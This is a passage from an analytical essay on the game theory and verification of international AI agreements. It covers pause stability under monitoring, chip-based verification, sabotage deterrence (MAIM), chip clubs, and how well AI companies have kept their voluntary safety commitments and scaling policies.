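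| Follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Never supportable |

In the half-price case, after month 31.8 the planned 36-month pause would end before a breakout could succeed, so the agreement doesn't fail at that point.

Safety research helps because it raises the value of keeping the agreement but not the value of cheating. Gan estimates that matching the leader's safety work would cut the risk under a 36-month joint pause by about a third. In the game, that cut raises C from 2.5 to 2.6, which adds more than six months to the agreement.

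Closer rivals have less time to respond to each other. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, and doesn't need to copy, catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring makes an agreement with this follower possible, but only for about the first five months, according to Gan's formula.

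If the two countries also have equally capable AI, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so whether an agreement can last depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a six-month lead is enough, no agreement can be sustained at the baseline cost. If a 12-month lead is needed, an agreement can last until month 12.4.

The date also depends on how power is divided. If the leader expects 55% of the control from a contested race instead of 50%, the follower has less to gain from restraint and more to gain from a breakout, so the date falls to month 10.8. At 60%, it falls to month 2.9.

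The direction of these changes is more believable than the dates. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the lag and catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, the research group that proposed Plan A. The baseline also fixes the leader's breakout time at 12 months. If the leader's growing computing power also shortened that time, and 12 months of its full-speed progress were decisive, the agreement would last only until month 12.4.

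The model also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start and remains undiscovered overtakes the leader's frozen AI. But the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. The follower therefore wins only if it can use its temporary lead, perhaps to attack or force concessions.

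The game also uses milder risks than the simulations do. With the simulated 80% risk from racing, a leader that discovered a breakout early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter anyone. The threat would become believable only after 6.1 months of safety research had made a race safe enough, and an agreement could then be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4. So governments that are very frightened of AI might need to spend several months on safety before they could deter each other.

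### Monitoring enough to be the better bet

Mutual racing remains an equilibrium in Gan's game even when monitoring deters cheating. The paper doesn't cover how much monitoring would make restraint risk-dominant, but the game's payoffs are enough to calculate this.

At the start of the pause, both response windows are 12 months. With a chance q of catching a breakout in time, racing against a paused rival is worth 3.2 − 2.2q and pausing against a racing rival is worth 0.6 + 0.4q. Restraint is risk-dominant if C − T exceeds P − S, or

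2.2q − 0.7 > 0.4 − 0.4q

which requires q to be above about 42%. The table leaves out the cost of monitoring, since both governments pay it whatever they do next.

| Findings a month | Chance of catching a breakout in time | T | C | P | S | Chance of rival restraint needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 32% | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 100% |
| 0.046 | 42% | 2.27 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 50% |
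| 0.056 | 49% | 2.13 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 36% |

With the least monitoring that deters cheating, a government should pause only if it is certain that its rival will. About 44% more monitoring lowers the required confidence to 50%. After costs, the agreement is then worth 1.26 to each side, compared with 1.64 under minimal monitoring and 1.0 from racing. Two governments that trusted each other completely would waste money on the extra monitoring, but governments that don't might never reach an agreement without it.

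Restraint can also remain an equilibrium after it has stopped being the better bet. At the most monitoring either government will pay for, restraint is the better bet under Harsanyi and Selten's test for unequal players only while the follower needs at least 8.6 months to catch up. In the baseline, this condition holds until about month 12, whereas an agreement remains possible until month 18.9.

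### What Plan A would check

Plan A calls for a five-year pause, and none of the dates in Gan's baseline comes close to that. The plan is set out in AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, which presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to 80,000 Hours' interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, one aim of the plan is to prevent AI systems that do AI research from causing a very rapid burst of progress.

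Plan A relies mainly on tracking chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and put them all in secure data centers that both sides can audit. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, and nearly all are in the two countries or in places that depend on those countries. Governments could tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check that they do.

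During the pause, inspectors would also need to confirm that declared data centers are running existing models (inference) and not training new ones. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* calls this "inference-only verification". Training would later resume under "Total Research Transparency", which would require frontier companies to publish their algorithms. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the plan an arms control deal that would let both countries take their time over safety without worrying that the other was cutting corners.

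Joint control of new chips may be the part of the agreement that matters most for how long the pause can last, because growth in computing power shrinks Gan's response window. If computing power kept doubling every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years. Extending Gan's equations that far gives a catch-up time of only about five weeks. Monitoring would then have to cost about a sixth of the baseline price to keep the agreement supportable.

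If computing power doubled only every two years, the leader would still have about nine months to respond after five years, according to the same equations. That is more than the 6.89 months needed, so on Gan's other assumptions the agreement could last the full five years even at the baseline monitoring cost. Limiting chip production would require the two governments to give up computing power they could use for other purposes, but they would not have to improve monitoring every year.

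Publishing research could help the follower catch up. Gan finds that halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Total transparency would give the follower the leader's methods and bring the two countries closer to equality, where an agreement needs the most monitoring. It would also make cheating easier to recognize, but the model doesn't compare these effects.

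Knowing where the declared chips are doesn't rule out a hidden project. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* accepts that the pause couldn't stop every secret project and that the danger would grow the longer the pause lasted. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A only makes research visible and leaves the countries with the most bargaining power to decide which kinds of training to ban. Even an exact report of what a company is doing doesn't help much if the two governments haven't agreed whether it is forbidden.

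### Building the checks into the chips

Inspectors might not need to visit every data center if they could check compliance through the chips themselves. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a small security processor to each AI chip. The processor would provide verifiable information about what the chip had done. It could also enforce rules on the chip's use, such as blocking the training of a model above a certain size until the model passes safety tests.

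The argument that such an agreement could be stable uses a simple game. Restraint by both sides is worth 1. Winning a race is worth 1.5, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A race carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the side that cheats first wins with probability w, cheating has an expected value of 1.5 × 0.9 × w, which is less than the value of restraint when w is below about 74%. The security processors would keep w down by exposing cheating before the cheater had built a large lead.

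The result is sensitive to the value of winning. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, cheating is the better choice once w exceeds 56%, so a modest head start is enough to break the agreement. A higher risk of catastrophe can offset this. In the original example, restraint is stable for any head start if the risk is above one-third (1 − 1/1.5). Aarne and Petrie give this limit as 1/1.5, or two-thirds, but that doesn't follow from their inequality.

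Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than human extinction is unrealistic. If defeat were worth 0.3, w would have to stay below about 68%.

As in Gan's game, restraint can be stable without being risk-dominant. If both sides race from the start and each has an even chance of winning, P is 0.675. Restraint is then risk-dominant only if the first cheater's chance of winning, w, is below about 62%, a figure that Aarne and Petrie don't calculate. A security processor that kept w at 70% would make an agreement possible, but wary governments would still have reason to race.

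Aarne and Petrie think chips that only report violations are probably safer than chips that enforce rules. If one country breaks a reporting agreement, its rival can respond at once, because nothing prevents it from using its own chips. If the chips enforce the rules, a country that secretly found a way around them could race while its rival was still restricted. But enforced rules would make a sudden collapse less likely. Countries with unrestricted chips could abandon an agreement overnight, and the race that followed might be very dangerous.

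Both versions require governments to trust the hardware. A rival that makes the chips could build in a secret weakness. To guard against this, each side could supply its own security processor, and the chip would lock itself if the two processors disagree. Inspectors could also take apart chips at random. If they check one chip in every thousand, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 tampered chips. Governments would also have to deal with older chips that lack security processors and chips that supposedly went missing in transit.

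A country with a large lead might not want to join. With an expected 80% chance of winning outside the agreement, it will prefer the agreement only if it thinks a race carries at least a 17% risk of catastrophe. The other country could offer it better terms to persuade it to join.

### When inspectors learn too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who sees enough to rule out a secret training run might also learn how a data center works, which military projects use it and how to attack it.

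Gan's model counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so this danger is an additional loss. Suppose each government loses a fixed amount from secrets that inspections expose. At the start of the baseline agreement, each is 0.64 better off than it would be in a race, so it could accept a loss up to that size. This advantage falls to 0.30 after a year and to only 0.04 after 18 months. A leak that both governments would tolerate at first could therefore end the agreement later, when the agreement needs more monitoring and benefits them less.

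One reply is that some checks reveal very little. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines how analysts can follow the construction and operation of large data centers from space. Satellite monitoring needs no permission, but the images can't show whether chips are training a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways of checking where chips are. Inspectors could start counting chips immediately and install cameras to check that they aren't moved, but this would require entering the data centers. Chips that can prove their location remotely would make most visits unnecessary and might reveal only roughly where they were.

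Other designs limit what the verifier learns about the computation itself. With Aarne and Petrie's security processors, a chip's owner would always know what information it was giving away and could refuse a request. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft, proposes a way for rival states to check each other's computation while protecting private information, using equipment they could add to existing data centers. It does not cover undeclared data centers, which it describes as an important problem that is more political than technical.

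Coe and Vaynman's objection is hardest to answer for undeclared sites. A government can show what happens in a declared data center through a narrow, well-designed test, but to show that it has no other data centers, it may have to let inspectors search places it keeps secret for unrelated reasons, such as military bases. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the conflict between transparency and security and the difficulty of proving a negative among the main challenges of verification, but still considers that AI verification may be workable. Controlling the supply of chips reduces the need for such searches, because a secret data center would still have to obtain chips.

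Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager argue in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) that when competing states know more about each other's capabilities, their safety choices can change in ways that either raise or lower the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2016 race model, information could raise the risk. It could also lower it if, for example, a state learned that its rival's capabilities were far from its own and took more care.

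Information can also undermine an agreement. Suppose the leader in Gan's baseline believes that the follower depends heavily on copying and would need a year to catch up. If inspections show that the follower can match the leader's pace through its own research alone, the leader learns that it has only six months to respond, and the agreement is no longer supportable at the baseline cost. The opposite discovery could make possible an agreement that governments had thought hopeless.

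Monitors can avoid part of this problem by reporting whether a country is complying without reporting how capable it is. A test could confirm that a data center hasn't run a large training job without revealing how good the models stored there are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, discovering a breach sooner never makes pacing harder to sustain, which supports this kind of openness.

But the separation can't be complete. A count of a country's chips is evidence that the country is complying, but it also helps a rival estimate how quickly the country could break out. Without the count, the rival couldn't judge how much monitoring it needs.

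## Can threats and rewards keep parties in an agreement?

Catching a government cheating achieves little if nobody wants to respond. A threat deters only if the party that made it would still prefer to carry it out after a violation. The threat to resume racing meets this condition in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

Large groups have more trouble enforcing an agreement. Take again the ten states that can each pay 5 to give all ten a benefit of 2. A state that stops contributing gains 3. If the other nine stopped in response, each of the nine would lose 13. If only two of them stopped, each would save 5 and lose 4, so both would be willing to do it, and the deserter would lose 4, more than it gained. But the seven states still contributing would also lose 4 each, and they would press the two to start again. Barrett argues that treaties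 with many members achieve so little because punishing a cheat usually hurts the punishers as a group, so they can credibly threaten only small punishments, which protect only a little cooperation.

Members also have to agree to act. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models a coalition whose voting rule determines whether it responds to an adversary. Suppose five members each judge correctly 80% of the time whether a violation has occurred. If all five must agree, they respond to only 33% of real violations. A simple majority responds to 94%, but it also punishes an innocent state about 6% of the time, which a unanimous group would almost never do.

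Withholding a public good is a poor way to punish a violator because it harms everyone. Governments could instead act directly against the violator's AI projects, or withhold something that only members receive, such as chips.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument and answer its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect rivals to disrupt a project that might overcome nuclear deterrence. Rivals couldn't rely on the project owner's promise to use superintelligence only in self-defense, and they would also be in danger if the owner lost control of it. A state that expects sabotage has less reason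 to start such a project.

MAIM is partly a prediction that states will behave this way and partly advice on making that behavior less dangerous. Under this advice, states would start with covert interference, move to open cyberattacks, and attack physically only as a last resort, so that limited early steps can warn a rival before anything worse happens. Governments would also discuss which projects they consider intolerable, build data centers away from cities, avoid heavily fortifying them, and eventually verify each other's conduct.

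The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but the two threats work differently. A country that has already suffered a nuclear attack can't save its cities by retaliating, so others may doubt that it would. A saboteur protects itself by acting before its rival succeeds. Tan explains that retaliation alone would not work here because a country that loses a race to AGI can no longer strike back. Sabotage would impose the penalty earlier, while that country can still act. The prospect of a more destructive nuclear war also makes a first strike less attractive, but in Tan's model the prospect of a worse AI disaster doesn't deter anyone.

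How reliable would it have to be? The condition is Gan's for catching a breakout, except that q is now the chance that sabotage stops a government that races alone, and M, that government's payoff if it does, replaces P:

q ≥ (T − C) / (T − M)

If T is 5 and C is 3, sabotage has to succeed 50% of the time when M is 1, 80% when M is 2.5, and 100% when M is 3.

The last case is close to an objection by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue that a government that halts its program loses about as much as it would to sabotage, so it may as well try to win. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can help even if it doesn't stop the race, because protecting a project against attack would take money and time, and the racer might switch to less provocative methods. Another reply depends on having an agreement. A government that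 halts along with its rival keeps its existing AI industry and no longer has to fear being overtaken, whereas one whose project is sabotaged may get neither benefit. M is then well below C, and an unreliable threat may be enough.

### Knowing when to attack

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), argue that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line (a nuclear attack), while MAIM has no equivalent. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line for MAIM at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. David Abecassis objects that such a process might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, according to most projections, it would take months to years.

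They also argue that a red line needn't be exact. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold by shutting down the power grid. This is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Attacking a grid also requires a deliberate decision, whereas research can become automated one task at a time. A leader could keep adding computing power in steps too small to justify an attack. Delaney calls this tactic salami-slicing in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*.

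MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that the argument depends on rivals being able to both observe and interrupt some stage of AI progress before it leads to smarter-than-human systems. In 2023, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data center. Such a treaty would at least define the violation in advance.

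Observing progress may be harder than defining the line. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centers more easily than they can notice a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a capable model built with unusually little computing power. Work spread across many laboratories is also harder to follow, and the espionage needed to follow it could help the spying country catch up.

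Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of making a bid in any year, and intelligence agencies detect 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. About two-thirds of their alarms would then be false. A government that waits for more evidence may act too late, and Arnold fears that each side would strike early because it expected the other to do so.

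Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM's transparency measures would reduce it. The first claim is fair, but a false alarm does more damage when governments have attack plans ready. Without such plans, a frightened government would probably speed up its own program, which is also dangerous but leaves months to discover the mistake.

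### Escalation

Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attack on fewer targets might fail to stop the program and still start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja consider frontier development easier to disrupt than Mazarr does, because it depends on very large facilities and fragile supply chains. It is uncertain how long that will last, since governments could disperse or fortify the work, although this would take years and slow them down in the meantime.

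Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who favor deterrence over racing, see a related danger. The main attraction of mutual deterrence is that it slows both sides down, but if better security made covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective, missile strikes would be the only threat left. Better protection against hackers, which most people would welcome for other reasons, could therefore make this kind of deterrence more dangerous. Delaney's list of policies that a supporter of MAIM might adopt includes leaving AI projects below the highest level of cybersecurity, which would help thieves as well as saboteurs.

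*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that threats of sabotage may be the default if governments agree on nothing else. It cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and cyberattacks on the nuclear programs of Iran and North Korea. These cases show that governments will sabotage a technology they fear. But the cases are weak evidence about a conflict between the United States and China, because Germany was already at war with the Allies, and Iran and North Korea were much weaker than the United States.

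Delaney puts rough odds on the prediction, taking China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader:

- a 70% chance that China comes to expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence;
- if so, a 60% chance that China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months;
- if both hold, a 60% chance that the United States backs down and doesn't risk a world war.

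Multiplying these gives about 25%. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is a high risk for a policy meant to keep the peace. Delaney treats the premises as largely independent but notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects strong retaliation. He also thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the countries were already fighting over Taiwan, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make such a war more likely.

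Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and much stronger defenses for data centers and the rest of society. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Its strategy aims neither to win the AI race nor to slow it. This emphasis on defense is nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice, since a well-defended data center is harder to sabotage.

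Resilience, like a reserve of idle chips, makes restraint less risky but also protects a country that cheats. Mazarr expects AI to advance through many small, uneven steps, without any country suddenly becoming dominant. If he is right, governments will seldom be desperate enough to attack. But if a country did seem about to gain a decisive advantage, its rival would then find it hardest to keep a promise not to attack.

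### When both sides sabotage anyway

Under MAIM, sabotage is supposed to be a response to a bid for dominance, but it may also be attractive when the rival has done nothing wrong. Schelling observed in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat to punish an action works only if the other side is assured that it won't be punished if it refrains. A government that gains from slowing its rival whether or not the rival seeks dominance can't easily give that assurance.

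*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a RAND paper, starts from this problem. Its first model is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The usual illustrative payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give this result with sabotage in place of racing, because each country then gets a higher payoff from sabotage whether the other cooperates or sabotages.

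Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes, and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring. He finds that each makes the competition more intense and less stable. The weapons have this effect because they make getting ahead more valuable and falling behind more harmful.

Repeated play usually helps cooperation, but it can undermine it when an early advantage lasts, for example when one party races alone for a year and that decides the contest. If sabotage yields 5 in the first year and 4 in every later year, even with the rival retaliating, it beats cooperation at 3 a year whatever the discount factor.

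Fear of being caught unprepared can also lead a government to act preemptively. In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, this fear can end a peace that neither side wants to break. Suppose a government's payoff is 3 if both sides cooperate, 2.5 if only it defects, 1 if both defect, and −5 if only its rival defects. The government then has to be at least 92% sure that its rival will cooperate before cooperating is the better choice.

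Root's last model adds dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems to others, and these can make cooperation possible. Suppose the payoffs are again 5 and 3, and each year of hostile competition permanently adds two percentage points to the yearly risk of a disaster that lowers each side's payoff by 50. In the first year, the added risk lowers a government's expected payoff by 1, which is less than the 2 it gains by sabotaging a peaceful rival. But that loss recurs every year and, at a discount factor of 0.9, adds up to about 10, so cooperation becomes the better choice.

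Mutual sabotage also remains an equilibrium if the rival's hostility would create the same risk anyway, as in Abraham and colleagues' model. Root has in mind cooperation to support nonproliferation, a more modest goal than a pause. Two governments could keep dangerous systems away from terrorists while continuing to compete with each other.

### Rewards for members only

A reward can keep a state in an agreement if leaving means losing the reward. The economist William Nordhaus applied this idea to climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of a climate club agree to a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. Nordhaus found that without penalties for outsiders, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little, while modest tariffs could support a large coalition that cut them substantially.

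In the ten-state example, each state gains 3 by staying out. A tariff that lowers an outsider's payoff by 4 would make joining the better choice, and members could impose it without ending their own contributions. The penalty is more credible than most because members may gain from a small tariff, which can push down the prices that foreign sellers charge before the tariff. Retaliation by outsiders would weaken the penalty, as it did in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, and Nordhaus's club would need changes in trade law to prevent retaliation. The Montreal Protocol used a narrower version of this penalty by restricting trade in CFCs.

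Trager and colleagues proposed a comparable scheme for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would certify countries whose AI rules met a common standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could limit exports of specialized chips to them. Under Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), the United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that join, and keep others from undercutting the rules.

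In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that set up something like a chip club. It gave 18 close partners nearly unrestricted access to advanced chips, capped sales to most other countries and kept existing bans on sales to China and other rivals. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. Its conditions concerned security and the diversion of chips to rivals. They did not require any country to slow its own AI development, so the rule provides little evidence about whether access to chips could persuade countries to do so.

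### When the excluded build their own

A chip club no longer gives states enough reason to join when they can make or buy good enough chips elsewhere. Suppose imported chips are worth 3 a year to a state and it loses 2 from the club's limits on AI, so it gains 1 by joining. If its own industry later produces chips worth more than 1 a year, or just over a third as much as the imports, it does better outside. The imports would then add less than the 2 it loses from the limits.

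Exclusion also gives a state a reason to build that industry. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. When suppliers cut it off, India continued with reactors of its own, and in 2008 the suppliers agreed to resume trade without requiring it to give up its weapons. Chips carry both risks, because they can help a country that later breaks its promise, and a country denied them may become a new supplier.

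China was already funding a domestic chip industry before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips in 2022, so the restrictions only partly explain its efforts. In 2024 it added a state investment fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. If Bessent is right that China remains many years behind, access to American chips is still a valuable reward. Selling China more of them might preserve that value by reducing demand for Chinese chips. But in Gan's model, more computing power also shortens the time a leader has to respond to a breakout.

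Members keep more leverage over a country if they rent it computing power in their own data centers than if they supply it with chips. They can cut off rented access almost at once, but the country keeps any chips it has already received. A country that can only rent knows it could be cut off, so it has more reason to build its own supply.

Rewards also have to be credible. A state that restrains itself now in return for later access must believe the supplier will still want to provide it. Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow them. Such reversals make a promise of access less valuable. They also weaken the threat to withhold access, since chip companies lose revenue under a ban and lobby to end it.

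Promises to share the benefits of advanced AI, such as income or medical advances, face a more serious version of this problem. They could make losing a race less frightening, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that a smaller winner's advantage favors restraint. But once a country became dominant, nobody could make it share. Delaney considers whether the United States could bind itself by building AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that block attempts to build replacements without this rule. He doubts the United States would want to restrict itself that much. Payments that begin before any country is dominant are more credible, as are joint projects in which each country holds something the others need.

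### What threats and rewards cost

Threats burden the side making them less than rewards do, because a threat that deters cheating is carried out only after a false alarm, while a reward has to be given every year. Suppose a government would gain 2 units by cheating and has a 50% chance of getting caught. To be deterred, it would have to lose at least 4 when caught, either through a punishment or by forfeiting a reward. If the other side gives up as much as the government gains from a reward or loses from a punishment, the reward takes 4 from the other side each year. Punishing after false alarms in 5% of years takes an average of 0.2 a year.

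The comparison changes if the punishment can start a war. If one mistaken attack in ten led to a war in which each side lost 1,000, the expected loss from punishment would rise by 5 a year and exceed the loss from giving the reward. Suspending chip deliveries is much less likely to end in war, and a government can resume them when it discovers a mistake. Some rewards also require little sacrifice from the giver, since chip companies want the sales. The main drawback may then be the computing power that the other country gains.

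A country that hopes to win everything by racing may need both a threat and a reward to stay in an agreement. At a discount factor of 0.9, a permanent reward of 4 a year is worth 40. If racing offers a 50% chance at a prize worth 100 and nothing otherwise, it is worth 50, so the reward alone is not enough. If threatened sabotage would cut the chance of winning to 30%, racing would be worth only 30, and the same reward would be enough.

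## Have AI firms kept their voluntary commitments?

Since 2023, AI companies have made many safety promises that carry little or no penalty if broken. Three sets of promises attracted the most signatories.

| Commitments | Who signed | Main promises | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 15 companies in 2023, and Apple in 2024 | Test models before release, protect model weights, report capabilities and risks | Nobody in particular |
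| Seoul AI summit, 2024 | 16 companies at first, 20 later | Publish a safety framework by February 2025, and don't build or release a model whose risks stay above the company's own limits | Mostly the companies themselves |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | More than two dozen companies; Meta refused | Document models, respect copyright, assess and reduce the gravest risks | The European Commission's AI Office |

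Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.

The companies' promises to the White House at first covered only models more powerful than any then available, and were to last only until regulations on the same issues took effect. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them, so outsiders had to rely on whatever the companies published.

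*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

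The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. Companies got a zero wherever the researchers found no public evidence, and most of the commitments didn't require them to publish any. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but a company that describes its defenses in detail also helps thieves. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%. Only 17% fits its other results. The remaining five companies met at most two of the three indicators each, so the average can't be above 21%.)

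A high score also doesn't prove that the promise changed what a company did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would want to advertise anyway. The best average, 92%, was for labeling AI-generated images and sound, partly because companies that make no such models got full marks. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. Barrett had the same suspicion about treaties. Sharing nonpublic safety information with the government is a better test, since companies have less commercial reason to do it, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for that.

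### Seoul and Brussels

In the more demanding Seoul commitments, each company agreed to set thresholds above which risks would be intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't. The signatories included companies from the United States, Europe, the Middle East, South Korea and China, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, reports that 11 companies have followed Anthropic in adopting a framework of this kind. Even if all 12 companies were among the 20 that signed in Seoul, eight signatories had still not done what they promised a year after the deadline.

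It is also hard to judge whether a firm has kept its promises. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public and published a summary of the model's safety tests about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

The EU code is different because it is linked to a law, the AI Act, which imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. Following the code is one way to show compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. But Meta still has to obey the Act, so refusing gained it much less than staying out of a purely voluntary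 agreement would.

In May, OpenAI (2026) explained how its safety practices fit the code and California's law. The Commission could not fine developers of these models until August 2026, so it is too early to say much about compliance.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the original as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment when it took effect on February 24, 2026.

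Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) promises a delay in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
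- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match it, though it does not necessarily promise to delay.

This leaves out a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases its commitments don't cover, but it doesn't promise to. Its reason is that if it stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. In the terms used for governments, Anthropic thinks S, the payoff to restraining alone, is too low, both for itself and for everyone else. It says this situation has not yet arisen.

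One can read the change as an honest admission that the promise was never likely to survive a real race. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic had warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Critics answer that the policy still read as an unconditional promise, and that people relied on it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the abandoned commitments include one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the commitments Anthropic signed in Seoul, which made no exception for cases where rivals were careless.

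The second clause is weak even as a reciprocal commitment. If Anthropic had four such competitors and each were 80% likely to provide strong evidence of safety, there would be only a 41% chance that all four did. And if every company adopted this clause alone, they could all be careless forever without breaking it. The first clause helps by making a clear leader go first, but the leader has to know it is leading, and companies keep their best models secret for months.

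In its framework, revised in April 2025, OpenAI says "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when it appeared.

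Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 9 out of 10 and a careless rival's rate 4. OpenAI could go down to 5 but not to 3. If every other company had the same rule, they could all end up just above 4, but none could become the new weakest and set off another round of cuts. So the clause limits how far safeguards can fall, but it still lets the least careful company lead the others to weaken theirs almost to its level. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but each company might honestly conclude that weakening its own safeguards would add little to the danger the rival had already created.

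Google DeepMind's framework contains a milder version of the idea. It presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted similar ones.

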